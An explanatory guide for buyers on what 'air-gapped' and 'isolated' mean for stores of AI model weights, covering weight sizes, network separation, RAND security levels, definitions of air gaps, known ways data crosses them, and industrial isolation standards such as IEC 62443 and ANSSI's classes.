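# Air gaps and network isolation for AI model weights: what the terms mean and what a buyer can verify

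## Model weights, the networks around them, and who is buying

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with access to the files can copy them and so obtain the model. Companies that hold weights put barriers around the machines that store and run them, and often call the result "isolated" or "air-gapped". Strictly, an air gap is a boundary with no physical connection across it, but vendors also use the term for cloud accounts behind a restrictive firewall. To tell which one a vendor is offering, a customer needs some background on weight files and networks, and a clear idea of what it can check from its position.

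Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation's study of how attackers might steal weights. It focuses on the weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work of building a model. Reported training costs for two models that are now old were $78 million (OpenAI's GPT-4) and nearly $200 million (Google's Gemini Ultra). A thief with the files avoids that expense but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the files. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, writes in *Security* that a thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer put in before release (Thiergart, 2025). A leaked file can't be recalled,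 and RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights. RAND excludes such models because guarding one copy does not stop anyone from getting the weights elsewhere.

### How large the files are

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the space each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters takes 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 2 terabytes at two bytes, a common format in training.

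Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits the one-byte rule closely, with 1 trillion parameters in 958.52 gigabytes of files (Willison 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Two newer open models use only a little over half a byte per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 has 1.7 trillion in 893 gigabytes (Willison 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). Outsiders mostly have to guess the size of closed models, and RAND's figure of "terabytes" for GPT-4 is also an outside estimate.

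RAND expected weights to keep growing and thought their size would help the defender, because a very large transfer is easier to spot or stop. How much it helps depends on theSPEED of the connection. At full speed, a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is not unusual inside a data centre, carries 1 terabyte in about 13 minutes. An office line of 100 megabits per second needs about 22 hours. Size does very little to stop someone who can walk out with a drive, since a 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

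### Where the copies sit

A developer has many sets of weights files for a single model. During training, the current weights are in the memory of the training cluster, the linked machines that do the computing. The software periodically saves them to disk as a checkpoint so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A long run produces many checkpoints, and a late one is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Once the model is in service, inference servers (the machines that run it to answer requests) load it into memory. A busy model needs many groups of these servers, each group holding a full copy.

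Researchers need copies as well. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, lists the work that requires direct access to weights: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the numbers inside a model compute). RAND's list of places where a model needs protection is similar, but it separates deployments by who runs or uses the model: the developer's own staff, the public through an API (an interface to which other firms' software sends requests), or another organisation that runs the model independently on its own premises.

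Some copies are stored less securely than these. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that weights were still sometimes on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to reduce this. In a table of recommended controls, RAND advises keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. It also recommends regular backups, which protect the developer against losing the model but create another copy that could be stolen.

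RAND treats additional, less secure copies of the weights as a separate attack route. An attacker can steal the weights from a forgotten copy even if the main store is well protected. A vendor's claim that its weights are air-gapped is therefore incomplete unless the vendor specifies which copies it means. Copies on inference servers are hard to isolate because customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour, an expectation RAND regards as a serious constraint.

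### A small cluster, and two ways to separate it

A company might run a model for its own staff on four servers. A storage server holds the weight files. Two GPU servers, which contain specialised chips for running AI models, load the files and do the computing. A gateway server takes questions from office computers, passes them to the GPU servers and returns the answers. The servers and office computers all plug into one switch, a box that carries traffic between them. A firewall sits between the switch and the internet.

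Each machine connects to the network through one or more network interfaces, which are ports with addresses. The gateway has two, one on the office side and one on the weight side. Both sides share a switch, so the administrator divides it into virtual LANs (VLANs), which makes it act as two separate switches. He gives each port a number, such as 10 for the weight side and 20 for the office side, and the switch delivers traffic only between ports with the same number.

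A machine needs a route to send anything beyond its own VLAN. A route is an entry in the machine's settings that pairs a range of addresses with the next device on the way to them. The storage server in this cluster has no route to the internet, but its cable would carry the traffic, and anyone with administrator rights on the server could add the route in seconds. The firewall passes or drops traffic based on rules about the traffic's source, destination and type. Its rules let office computers browse the web and drop everything between the internet and the weight side.

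Egress is data leaving a network or machine. "No egress" may mean only that machines inside the boundary cannot open connections to the outside. Every answer the gateway sends is still data leaving the weight side. A typical firewall between the gateway and the office would let those answers through because a staff computer started the exchange. An intruder who controlled the gateway could send pieces of the weight files instead of answers, and the traffic might look much the same to the firewall.

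The management network is the set of connections that administrators use to run, update and monitor the equipment. Most servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, often with its own port. An administrator can use it to restart the server, reinstall its software or watch its screen from another building, even while the main machine is switched off. The switch also has an administrative login, and anyone who gets into it can renumber the VLANs. Network diagrams tend to omit all this. If the controllers' ports plug into the office side, an intruder in the office can reach the storage server without going through VLAN 10.

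So far all the separation in this cluster is logical. It depends on configuration, and the equipment that could carry traffic between the two sides is already in place. Separation by encryption on a shared line is also logical. Physical separation would require a second switch with its own cables for the weight side, a separate management network, and no device attached to both sides, so the gateway would have to be removed. Staff could then use the model only at a terminal on the weight side, which most companies would probably not accept.

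As a quick test, the separation is logical if someone could let data cross just by editing a setting, and physical if they would have to bring a cable, a wireless card or a USB stick.

Logical separation is still worth having, because a well-maintained firewall stops many attackers and costs far less than a duplicate set of equipment. But the customer has to trust more things, above all that the settings haven't changed since they were last checked and that the switch's software has no exploitable flaw. Physical separation can also lapse if a technician plugs in a cable to fix a problem and forgets to remove it, but an inspector can at least find the cable.

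### RAND's five levels

How much separation is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of weights by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
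| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion |

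The attacker classes are labelled OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of research secrets, reprints these classes. It calls the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for those secrets, so WSL3 is the same as SL3. The numbered security levels in the industrial standard IEC 62443 are a different scale.

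RAND lists measures for each level, and each list includes all the measures from the levels below. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but makes a weaker claim for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations in its class. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

No network arrangement is enough by itself to reach a security level. SL3 already covers disgruntled employees, and disconnecting a network does little to stop someone who works inside it. RAND says that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap somewhere else. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND describes its lists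 as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a vendor's claim to be "at SL3" is a judgement, and a customer should ask who made it.

### Three buyers

The on-premises buyer runs a supplied model on machines in its own building and has several large models to choose from. Mistral, a French developer, put the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 on the file-sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a compatible Dell server, the XE9780 with NVIDIA B300 chips. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 800 billion parameters, needs about a terabyte of memory. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that it can run on two linked desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each, or on four smaller ones for roughly $38,000.

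This buyer can check the most. In the example cluster it owns every part, so its staff can follow the cables, read the switch's settings, record what passes through the firewall, or unplug the internet line and see whether the model still works. It usually cannot see inside the vendor's software, and the vendor may want a remote connection for support. With an open model, the supplied files are not secret, but the separation still protects things such as the documents staff feed to the model and any weights the buyer has fine-tuned on them. A vendor that supplies closed weights also has to worry about keeping them secret, because they are stored in a building the customer controls.

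A hosted-service buyer sends requests to a model on the vendor's machines. Like the office computers in the example, it is on the far side of the gateway, but here the buyer doesn't own the gateway. It sees only an address and the answers that come back, which don't show whether the storage server has its own switch or shares one with the vendor's email. The buyer still needs to protect its own data and perhaps a model the vendor has fine-tuned for it, and to know that nobody has tampered with the weights it relies on. For evidence, it depends on the vendor's documents, auditors, contract terms and, in some cases, attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware about the firmware and software it is running.

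A developer that is a tenant owns the weights and rents somewhere to keep them. It may put its own machines in another company's data centre, which is called colocation, or rent machines from a cloud provider. In colocation, it can open its own racks and trace its cables to the point where they leave the rack. In a cloud account, it sets routes and firewall rules, but the network it configures is largely software running on the provider's equipment. The separation it can see from inside the account is therefore logical, whatever the physical wiring. The provider also controls the management network, which gives it forms of access that the developer may be unable to observe. However, RAND notes that organisations gain a range of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and a developer that rents on a very large scale can negotiate for inspection rights that a small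 customer would not get.

The vendor of a hosted service may itself rent servers from a cloud provider. The buyer is then two contracts away from the company that runs the physical network, and the vendor can pass on only what the cloud provider has let it see about that network.

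## The strict definition of an air gap and what still crosses one

US government documents take their definition of an air gap from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference for people who write internet standards, also known as RFC 4949. It defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are "not connected physically" and where any logical connection "is not automated", so data crosses only when a person moves it. Shirey's example is a room with a computer on each side and someone carrying a disk between them.

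The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for sensitive US government networks, adopted this wording in its glossary, CNSSI 4009. CNSS (2015) credits RFC 4949 but leaves out the example. The glossary applies to federal departments and to contractors that handle classified or controlled information, so defence suppliers can reasonably be expected to know the term. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), reprinted the same definition. The US standards institute, NIST, publishes a compiled *Glossary* that now draws on a 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009, and warns readers not to treat its entries as "official" or "preferred". A vendor that cites "the NIST definition" should therefore name the source document and its year.

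### What the two conditions require

In the four-server cluster described earlier, the storage server and the office computers plug into the same switch. This shared equipment fails the physical condition, so there is no air gap between them, however strict the firewall is.

The manual condition permits more data transfer than people tend to expect. A logical connection is any arrangement by which data from one system ends up in the other. If an administrator copies the week's logs to a disk every Friday and carries it to the office, that is a regular logical connection, but it is compatible with an air gap because a person moves the data. The definition excludes software that moves the data by itself, but it doesn't limit how much data crosses.

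An air gap also lies between two particular systems, so a vendor who calls a store air-gapped needs to say what it is air-gapped from. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, faced this problem in 2017 when they tried to define the term for their industry. One working draft allowed an air-gapped system to connect to a single utility network, provided that network had no physical path to the internet. In *Definitions of Air Gapped and Offline Systems*, a participant who signed as Tim objected that this wording made it hard to forbid cables to machines that were off the internet but had poor access controls. He suggested that the operator first identify a security perimeter, then count a system as air-gapped only if nothing outside the perimeter connects to it or can reach it. A buyer can ask the vendor for a drawing with this perimeter marked on it.

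### Where the sources differ

CNSS also used "air gap" in another sense, in its definition of *logical perimeter*, which NIST reproduces on its page for that term. A system's logical perimeter includes everyone who receives its output without reliable human review, and the place where that review happens is commonly called an "air gap."

Under RFC 4949, someone has to carry the data but need not look at it, so a courier with a sealed, encrypted drive satisfies the definition. The logical-perimeter sense requires a person with authority to check the contents. A reviewer can read a two-page report but not a terabyte of weights, and so can check little more than the weight file's size and type and whether it matches a list of approved files.

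The certificate industry has a stricter definition. Its most valuable secret is the root private key, which a thief could use to forge certificates that browsers would accept. The CA/Browser Forum's *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) define "air-gapped" as physically and logically separated, disconnected and isolated from all other systems. The definition has no exception for manual transfer, and "system" includes any equipment that stores data. On a literal reading, a USB stick is a system, so plugging one in ends the air gap. The Forum's members probably didn't intend this, since a root system is of little use if nothing it signs can leave. The same document requires systems holding root keys to be on physically separate networks from the certificate authority's other infrastructure, but it also refers to root systems "Air-Gapped and otherwise", so a full air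 gap is not compulsory.

Other definitions are looser. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines the verb "air gap" as to physically separate or isolate a system, with no condition about manual transfer. The journalist Kim Zetter, in testimony to a US House subcommittee, explained "air-gapped" as not directly connected to the internet (Zetter (2025), in *Fully Operational*). Under that definition, a machine with no internet connection of its own would count as air-gapped even if it were on an office network that had one. Vendors use the term even more broadly. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside the physical kind.

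### Seven hard cases

These verdicts apply the RFC 4949 definition, with one addition for radio that the text below explains.

| Case | Air gap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-carried USB drive | Yes | A person moves the data, as with Shirey's disk |
| Data diode (hardware that passes data one way only) | No | It is a physical connection, and data crosses it automatically |
| Unplugged cable | Yes, while it is out | Nothing joins the two sides until someone plugs it in |
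| Disabled wireless card | No | Someone can restore the link by changing a setting |
| Virtual LAN | No | Both sides share a switch |
| Shared management network | No | Both sides connect to the same administrative equipment |
| Encrypted line between two sites | No | A line joins the sites, and data crosses it automatically |

A USB drive carried by hand meets the manual condition only while the person carrying it controls what is on it. Malware on one machine can write hidden files to any drive that someone plugs in, and malware on the other side can read them. The person then carries data across without knowing it, so the transfer is no longer under human control and the manual condition fails, even though nobody has touched the equipment.

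A data diode fails both conditions of the strict definition, but a buyer worried about theft may still do better with one. If the diode points inward, updates can enter through it and nothing can leave that way. An air gap that staff cross every day with drives gives no such guarantee. Which one protects the weights better depends on what else goes in and out of the room.

A system with an unplugged network cable meets the strict definition, but only while the cable stays unplugged. A fast data-centre link can carry a terabyte in minutes, so plugging the cable in over a lunch break is enough to copy out a model's weights. An inspector who comes the next morning will find the cable unplugged again.

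Shirey's wording is least helpful for radio, because it is unclear whether two machines in wireless contact are "connected physically". In 2022 the certificate industry's network security group discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, wanted a stricter test. He expected that nobody could overcome an air gap without physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where there shouldn't be one or a switch in an unexpected position. He worried that people would think software settings could provide "the absence of wireless connections". His reading seems the right one for a buyer. A wireless card disabled in software can be turned back on the same way, so the machine has an air gap only once someone has taken the card out. The lunch-break cable shows that his test is also hard to meet, since a cable that is plugged in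 and later removed leaves no evidence unless there is a seal on the port or a camera on the rack.

A shared management network is the easiest of these to overlook. An operator may buy separate switches and cables for data but still connect every server's baseboard controller to one console. The operator can then truthfully say that no data network joins the two sides, even though the console connects them.

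The encrypted line between the two sites provides only logical separation, even if the operator argues that the sites are one system with an air gap around both. The line leaves the building, and the encryption device at each end connects to a telephone company's equipment. The encryption is still a serious protection, because someone who taps the line gets only scrambled data.

A model that answers requests over a network cannot be air-gapped from the people sending them, because the answers go out automatically. A hosted-service vendor may keep copies of the model in an air-gapped store, but the copies that serve its customers are outside it.

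### "The store is air-gapped, so the weights cannot leave"

Even if a vendor means "air-gapped" in the strict sense, the second half of this sentence doesn't follow from the first, because the definition allows people to carry data across. The argument needs four more premises:

1. The air gap exists as drawn, with no connection that the operator has missed.
2. It surrounds every copy of the weights.
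3. Nobody carries the weights across, knowingly or unknowingly.
4. The weights cannot escape as radio, sound or light.

Whether the premise about copies holds varies by organisation. The loose copies on researchers' laptops that Thiergart described in 2025 would make it false even if nobody accessed the store. The evidence on the other three premises applies more generally.

#### Connections the operator has missed

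FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk* reports what Seán McGurk, a former director of the US Department of Homeland Security's national centre for cybersecurity and communications, told a conference after he had moved to a private security company. He said he had conducted over 500 assessments of critical infrastructure around the world. Each time, the operator told him there was no connection to the outside, and he never found that to be true. On average, he found about 11 direct connections between the industrial control systems and the owner's business network. Some were as innocent as a printer that both sides shared to save money.

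The figures are a practitioner's summary of his own work, and McGurk gave no breakdown by year, industry or method. He was speaking for a company that sold security, at an event that Intel sponsored. The operators denied a link to the internet, but the 11 connections ran to the business network, which an intruder would have had to enter first. A purpose-built weight store may also lack the reasons that utilities and factories have to join the two networks. Even with these limits, a record of no correct answers in 500 is hard to dismiss, and a buyer should probably give very little weight to an operator's unsupported word that nothing is connected.

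#### What people carry

The best-known crossing of an air gap is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Zetter, who wrote a book on the operation, says the plant's systems had no direct internet connection and the attackers needed an insider to bring the code in secretly. The malware probably arrived in late 2007 and went undetected until 2010.

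Once inside, Stuxnet could operate without instructions from outside. Its first version recorded 30 days of normal readings, then closed valves on some of the centrifuges while playing the recorded readings back to the engineers. It also switched off the safety system that should have shut the machines down. Stuxnet hid its own code from engineers who inspected the industrial controllers, and it infected any clean copy they loaded.

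Stuxnet shows that hostile code can reach an air-gapped machine and do damage, but someone stealing weights must also get a terabyte out. Copies of Stuxnet turned up on machines far beyond Natanz, but they may have spread from other infected computers, so they don't show that anything left through the gap. For three years, the staff at Natanz were also looking at displays that the attackers controlled, so a system's own displays may not be reliable evidence of what is happening.

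The Agent.btz malware is closer to theft. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the code spread through both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the code had set up a position from which data could go to servers under foreign control. That does not establish that any secrets were taken.

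*Jumping the air gap* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET, examined 17 sets of malware tools that attackers had built over about 15 years to reach air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. In 2024 ESET described another group, GoldenJackal, which had used USB drives to steal files from isolated machines at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and at a government organisation in Europe, where the activity ran until March 2024. ESET could study only attacks that somebody had caught, and its sample may overrepresent USB drives because malware on them leaves files for analysts to find, while a radio signal doesn't. Even so, a buyer with limited time should ask about USB drives before more exotic methods.

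These tools mostly targeted documents, which are small enough to hide among the other files on a drive. An employee cannot accidentally carry out a terabyte of weights on a half-full USB stick, so unknowing couriers are a weaker threat to large weights than to documents, passwords or keys.

Someone who knowingly carries a 1-terabyte drive out of a building in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits per second, faster than the data-centre connection in the earlier example. Copying the files to the drive takes extra time, but the air gap doesn't affect that step because it happens inside the isolated network.

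#### Radio, sound and light

Computers give off radio waves, sound and light as they work, and researchers have shown that malware on an isolated machine can use them to send data to a nearby receiver. Most published demonstrations have run at between a few bits and a few kilobits per second, though some have been faster. The rate matters because the time needed to send data is its size in bits divided by the rate.

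At 1 kilobit per second, sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate takes about a quarter of a second.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 1 gigabyte | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | 25 years | 25,000 years |
| 1 kilobit per second | 0.26 seconds | 93 days | 250 years |
| 1 megabit per second | Under a thousandth of a second | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

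To take a terabyte within a year, the attacker would have to sustain about 250 kilobits per second without anyone noticing the malware or the receiver. At 1 kilobit per second, about 4 gigabytes would leak in a year, or 0.4% of the weights, which almost certainly won't run as a model. The premise that radio, sound and light are too slow to leak the weights therefore holds fairly well for the largest models. It is weaker for small ones, since an 8-gigabyte model would leak in full in about two years.

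Other data in the same room can leak in far less time than model weights. A long contract with 600 kilobytes of text takes 80 minutes at 1 kilobit per second. For an on-premises buyer running an open model, leakage mainly threatens such documents.

A key is useful only to someone who also has the files it unlocks. If every copy of the weights is behind the air gap, a thief with the key would still need the 250 years to leak the weights themselves. But operators make backups, and may keep an encrypted copy in another building or send one by courier. A thief who has already taken such a copy needs only the 256-bit key to get the whole model, and even a slow leak can supply that. A buyer should therefore ask where encrypted copies exist outside the air gap, and whether the machine that holds their keys is protected against leakage.

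### What a true air gap achieves

The vendor could defensibly say that nobody can copy the weights over a network, so a thief would have to get a person or an object in and back out again. This is a weaker claim than "the weights cannot leave", but the protection is still worth paying for.

Above all, an air gap stops attackers who work only remotely. Zetter describes a researcher whose automated scan of the internet in 2013 found 30,000 systems that anyone could operate remotely without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York. The attack on Natanz, by contrast, required an insider, and recruiting one is slow and expensive and may expose the operation. An attacker who succeeds this way also can't easily repeat the attack against ten other companies the following week.

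An air gap also prevents intruders from controlling an attack live. Someone who breaks into a connected network can look around, try things and adapt, but code that enters an air-gapped network has to carry its instructions with it, so its makers must know a great deal beforehand. The makers of Stuxnet knew the model numbers of the equipment at Natanz and built a makeshift set of centrifuges to test the attack. Someone trying to steal model weights would at least have to know where the files were and what would carry them out.

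A guard can log every drive that enters or leaves an air-gapped room, since there may be only a few a day, whereas a busy network link carries far too much traffic for anyone to inspect each item. The CA/Browser Forum requires at least two authorised people for physical access to any system with root keys, and the same rule would suit a weight store. Large weights are also harder to carry out. If the largest drive that staff may take out holds 64 gigabytes, removing a terabyte takes 16 trips. This limit works only if staff are searched thoroughly when they leave, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold a terabyte.

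IBM notes that physically separate systems take significant effort to update, since someone has to bring in every patch by hand. McGurk said that operators of industrial control systems still worried about "zero-decade vulnerabilities", flaws that nobody had fixed or was going to fix. If malware does cross the gap, the software it reaches may therefore be older and weaker than on a connected machine. An operator that updates its store once a quarter leaves some publicly known flaws open for three months at a time, and meanwhile relies on the gap and on whoever checks the drives to keep out anything that could exploit those flaws.

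## Isolation classes in industrial control standards

Under the strict definition, two systems either have an air gap between them or they don't. Most factories, power companies and nuclear plants have to send at least some data from their machinery to an office, so their standards define several levels of separation. A buyer can use these levels to describe arrangements that fall short of an air gap. None of the five main schemes defines "air gap" as a separate class.

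NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the American nuclear industry's trade body, describes critical plant systems as isolated by either air gaps or hardware isolation devices. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more sceptical of isolation. Its *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025) lists as a common misconception the belief that industrial networks are safe because they are isolated. ANSSI replies that many of these networks are connected to business networks, that USB sticks and maintenance consoles carry viruses into the isolated ones, and that the growing demand for plant data makes watertight isolation "utopique" in the long run.

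### How IEC 62443 divides a system

IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, presses and turbines. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment, and part 3-3 contains the technical requirements for a whole system.

The owner first draws a boundary around the system and divides everything inside it into zones. A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3*, a supplier's guide to the standard, adds that every asset has to be in a zone. The owner then identifies the conduits, which are groups of communication channels that connect zones and have the same security needs. One cable may carry two conduits, and one conduit may use several cables.

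Next, the owner gives each zone and conduit a target level from 1 to 4, according to the attacker it should withstand. The table shows the attacker at each level and the main "restricted data flow" requirements in part 3-3. The requirements in each row add to those in the rows above.

| IEC level | Attacker | Network segmentation | Zone boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL1 | Someone careless or casually curious | Logical separation of control networks from other networks | Monitoring and control of traffic |
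| IEC SL2 | Deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills | Physical segmentation | Default denial: traffic passes only if a rule allows it |
| IEC SL3 | Sophisticated attacker with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | Network services that work without any connection to outside networks | Island mode and fail close |
| IEC SL4 | As for IEC SL3, but with extended resources and high motivation | Logical and physical isolation of critical networks from less critical ones | Nothing further |

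Island mode is the ability to cut all communication across the boundary on command. Fail close means the boundary also shuts when the device guarding it breaks down. Two further requirements under the same heading in Part 3-3 restrict email and similar messages between people and keep applications of different importance apart. IEC sells the text, and much of what is written about it is second-hand summary. Before writing a level into a contract, a buyer should check these assignments against a purchased copy of the 2013 edition or any later one.

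Physically segmented networks use separate switches and cables, but a firewall or gateway may still connect them at a controlled point, so physical segmentation is weaker than full physical separation. Even so, VLANs on one shared switch meet the segmentation requirement only at IEC SL1.

#### Target, capability and achieved level

A bare claim of "IEC SL3" could mean any of three things:

- **Target level:** the protection that the owner has decided a zone or conduit needs.
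- **Capability level:** the protection that a product or system can provide if someone configures it correctly.
- **Achieved level:** the protection that the installed system provides when someone assesses it.

The requirements in part 3-3 are about a system's capabilities. A system meets the physical segmentation requirement if it can run on separate networks, even if the installer connects everything to one switch. So a supplier can truthfully advertise a high capability level without knowing anything about the buyer's site.

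A capability claim can also leave out the boundary. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for control software, lists zone boundary protection, default denial, island mode and fail close as "Not Applicable". This is legitimate, because IEC 62443 assigns those functions to network devices. But a buyer could collect a certificate for every program in a zone and still have no evidence of how the zone's boundary is protected.

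### ANSSI's classes

ANSSI grades a system by the harm that an attack on it could do to the country. Its method has four classes, for low, moderate, high and catastrophic impact. The assessor lists the feared events, such as a loss of control over a chemical process, and rates each one from 1 to 4 on separate scales for human, environmental and macroeconomic harm. An owner may add a scale for its own financial losses. The worst single rating decides the class:

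Class = the maximum, over all scales *s* and all feared events *e*, of Level*ₛ*(*e*)

The earlier edition had three classes and also considered how likely an attack was. ANSSI found that this was circular, because each new security measure made an attack less likely and so lowered the class that had justified the measure. ANSSI now determines the class before counting any countermeasures. A vendor could make the same mistake by arguing that its weight store needs little protection because it already has a good firewall.

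The current method dates from March 2025, and an English edition, ANSSI's *Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025), followed in December. A supplier that mentions three classes is using the old edition. ANSSI's *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025), a companion volume from November 2025 with the same main title as the method, sets out the measures for each class. Each class generally adds measures to those of the class before it.

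| Class | Separation between zones | Management network | Link to the business network | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filtering, with default denial | Dedicated; physical separation, or logical if that is impossible | Firewall | No check specified |
| 2 | Physical preferred, logical as a fallback | Physical separation, with encrypted tunnels as a fallback | One-way outward; a firewall can enforce the direction | The owner must be able to produce evidence |
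| 3 | As class 2 | Separate administration workstation for class 3 | One-way outward through a one-way gateway | ANSSI recommends a qualified outside body |
| 4 | Physical separation from lower classes; logical separation "strongly discouraged" | Separate administration workstation for class 4 | One-way outward, optionally through a data diode that ANSSI has approved; no traffic inward | ANSSI recommends a qualified outside body |

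Even class 4 does not require an air gap, since it allows a diode. It comes close for traffic coming in from the business network, which ANSSI wants operators to prohibit entirely. ANSSI also advises against remote maintenance of class 4 systems. Operators that cannot avoid it must treat the remote equipment and the line as part of the class 4 system and protect them the same way. A vendor that wants a support connection into an isolated weight store could reasonably face the same condition.

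These are recommendations, and ANSSI describes them as a minimum that is not enough for highly critical systems. ANSSI labels its recommendation of physical separation between zones with the IEC 62443 part 3-3 requirement for isolating critical networks, which belongs to IEC SL4. It gives the same label to the fallback, for which it suggests VLANs. A reference to that requirement in a vendor's compliance table may therefore not prove physical separation, and a buyer should still ask whether the zones use separate switches.

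### Nuclear plants, power grids and NIST's guide

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators of power reactors to protect their digital systems from attack, and its Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to do so. The guide divides a plant's networks into five levels, from 0 on the outside to 4 at the centre, which contains the safety and control systems. Data may flow only outward between levels 4 and 3 and between levels 3 and 2. A computer at a lower level may not open a connection to one at a higher level.

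NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the public draft of the guide's first revision, allows plants to use other methods if they can justify them. The NRC issued the final revision in February 2023 and has since drafted changes to a newer guide, numbered 5.96, in *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026), so a supplier that claims to follow "NRC guidance" should give the guide's number and revision. Graded zones remain the usual approach for new designs. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, used them for a type of reactor cooled by liquid sodium in *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026).

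Nuclear plants get closer outside scrutiny than most industrial sites. The operator must submit a security plan with its licence, and the NRC inspects how the plant carries it out. The rule requires "high assurance" that systems are adequately protected, but the NRC treats this as equivalent to reasonable assurance.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, use the term "electronic security perimeter". This is a logical border around a network that connects important grid systems by a routable protocol, meaning one whose traffic can pass between networks. Traffic crossing the border must go through an identified access point, where the operator allows only what it needs and records why. A network with no outside connection still needs a defined perimeter, so "inside an electronic security perimeter"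 can describe an air-gapped network or one behind an ordinary firewall. NERC has been revising its definitions to suit virtual machines, so the version matters here too.

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) is the third revision of SP 800-82, the guide to industrial systems from the US standards institute, NIST. It covers building controls and transport systems as well as factories. An appendix adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and the organisation chooses an arrangement that satisfies those controls. The guide does not define levels of isolation, so a buyer learns almost nothing about a system's physical connections from a claim of compliance with SP 800-82 alone.

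| Scheme | What it requires | Does software separation suffice? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Zones, controlled conduits and a level for each | For segmentation, only at IEC SL1 | The owner, or an assessor it hires |
| NIST SP 800-82 Rev. 3 | Controls adapted to low, moderate or high impact | Often, depending on the controls chosen | The organisation or its assessors |
| NRC Guide 5.71 | Five levels, with one-way flow outward from the inner two | Generally not around the innermost systems | The NRC, by reviewing plans and inspecting plants |
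| ANSSI's classes | Separation that becomes stricter with the possible harm | Yes in class 1, as a fallback in classes 2 and 3, strongly discouraged in class 4 | The owner; a qualified body recommended for classes 3 and 4 |
| NERC CIP | A logical border with controlled access points | Yes | Regional bodies that audit on NERC's behalf |

### A weight store divided into zones

One example is the four-server cluster from earlier, which shares one switch with the office computers. Suppose the company has fine-tuned a valuable model and expects attacks by criminal groups, but not by a foreign intelligence agency.

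The storage server and both GPU servers belong in one weight zone, because all three hold the weights. The gateway gets its own zone because office users have to reach it. The office computers form a third zone. A management zone contains the administrators' workstation, the switches' administrative logins and the network that reaches the servers' baseboard controllers.

| Conduit | Zones it joins | What it carries | Treatment |
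|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Gateway and weight zone | Questions in, answers out | One service between named machines; the gateway drops everything else |
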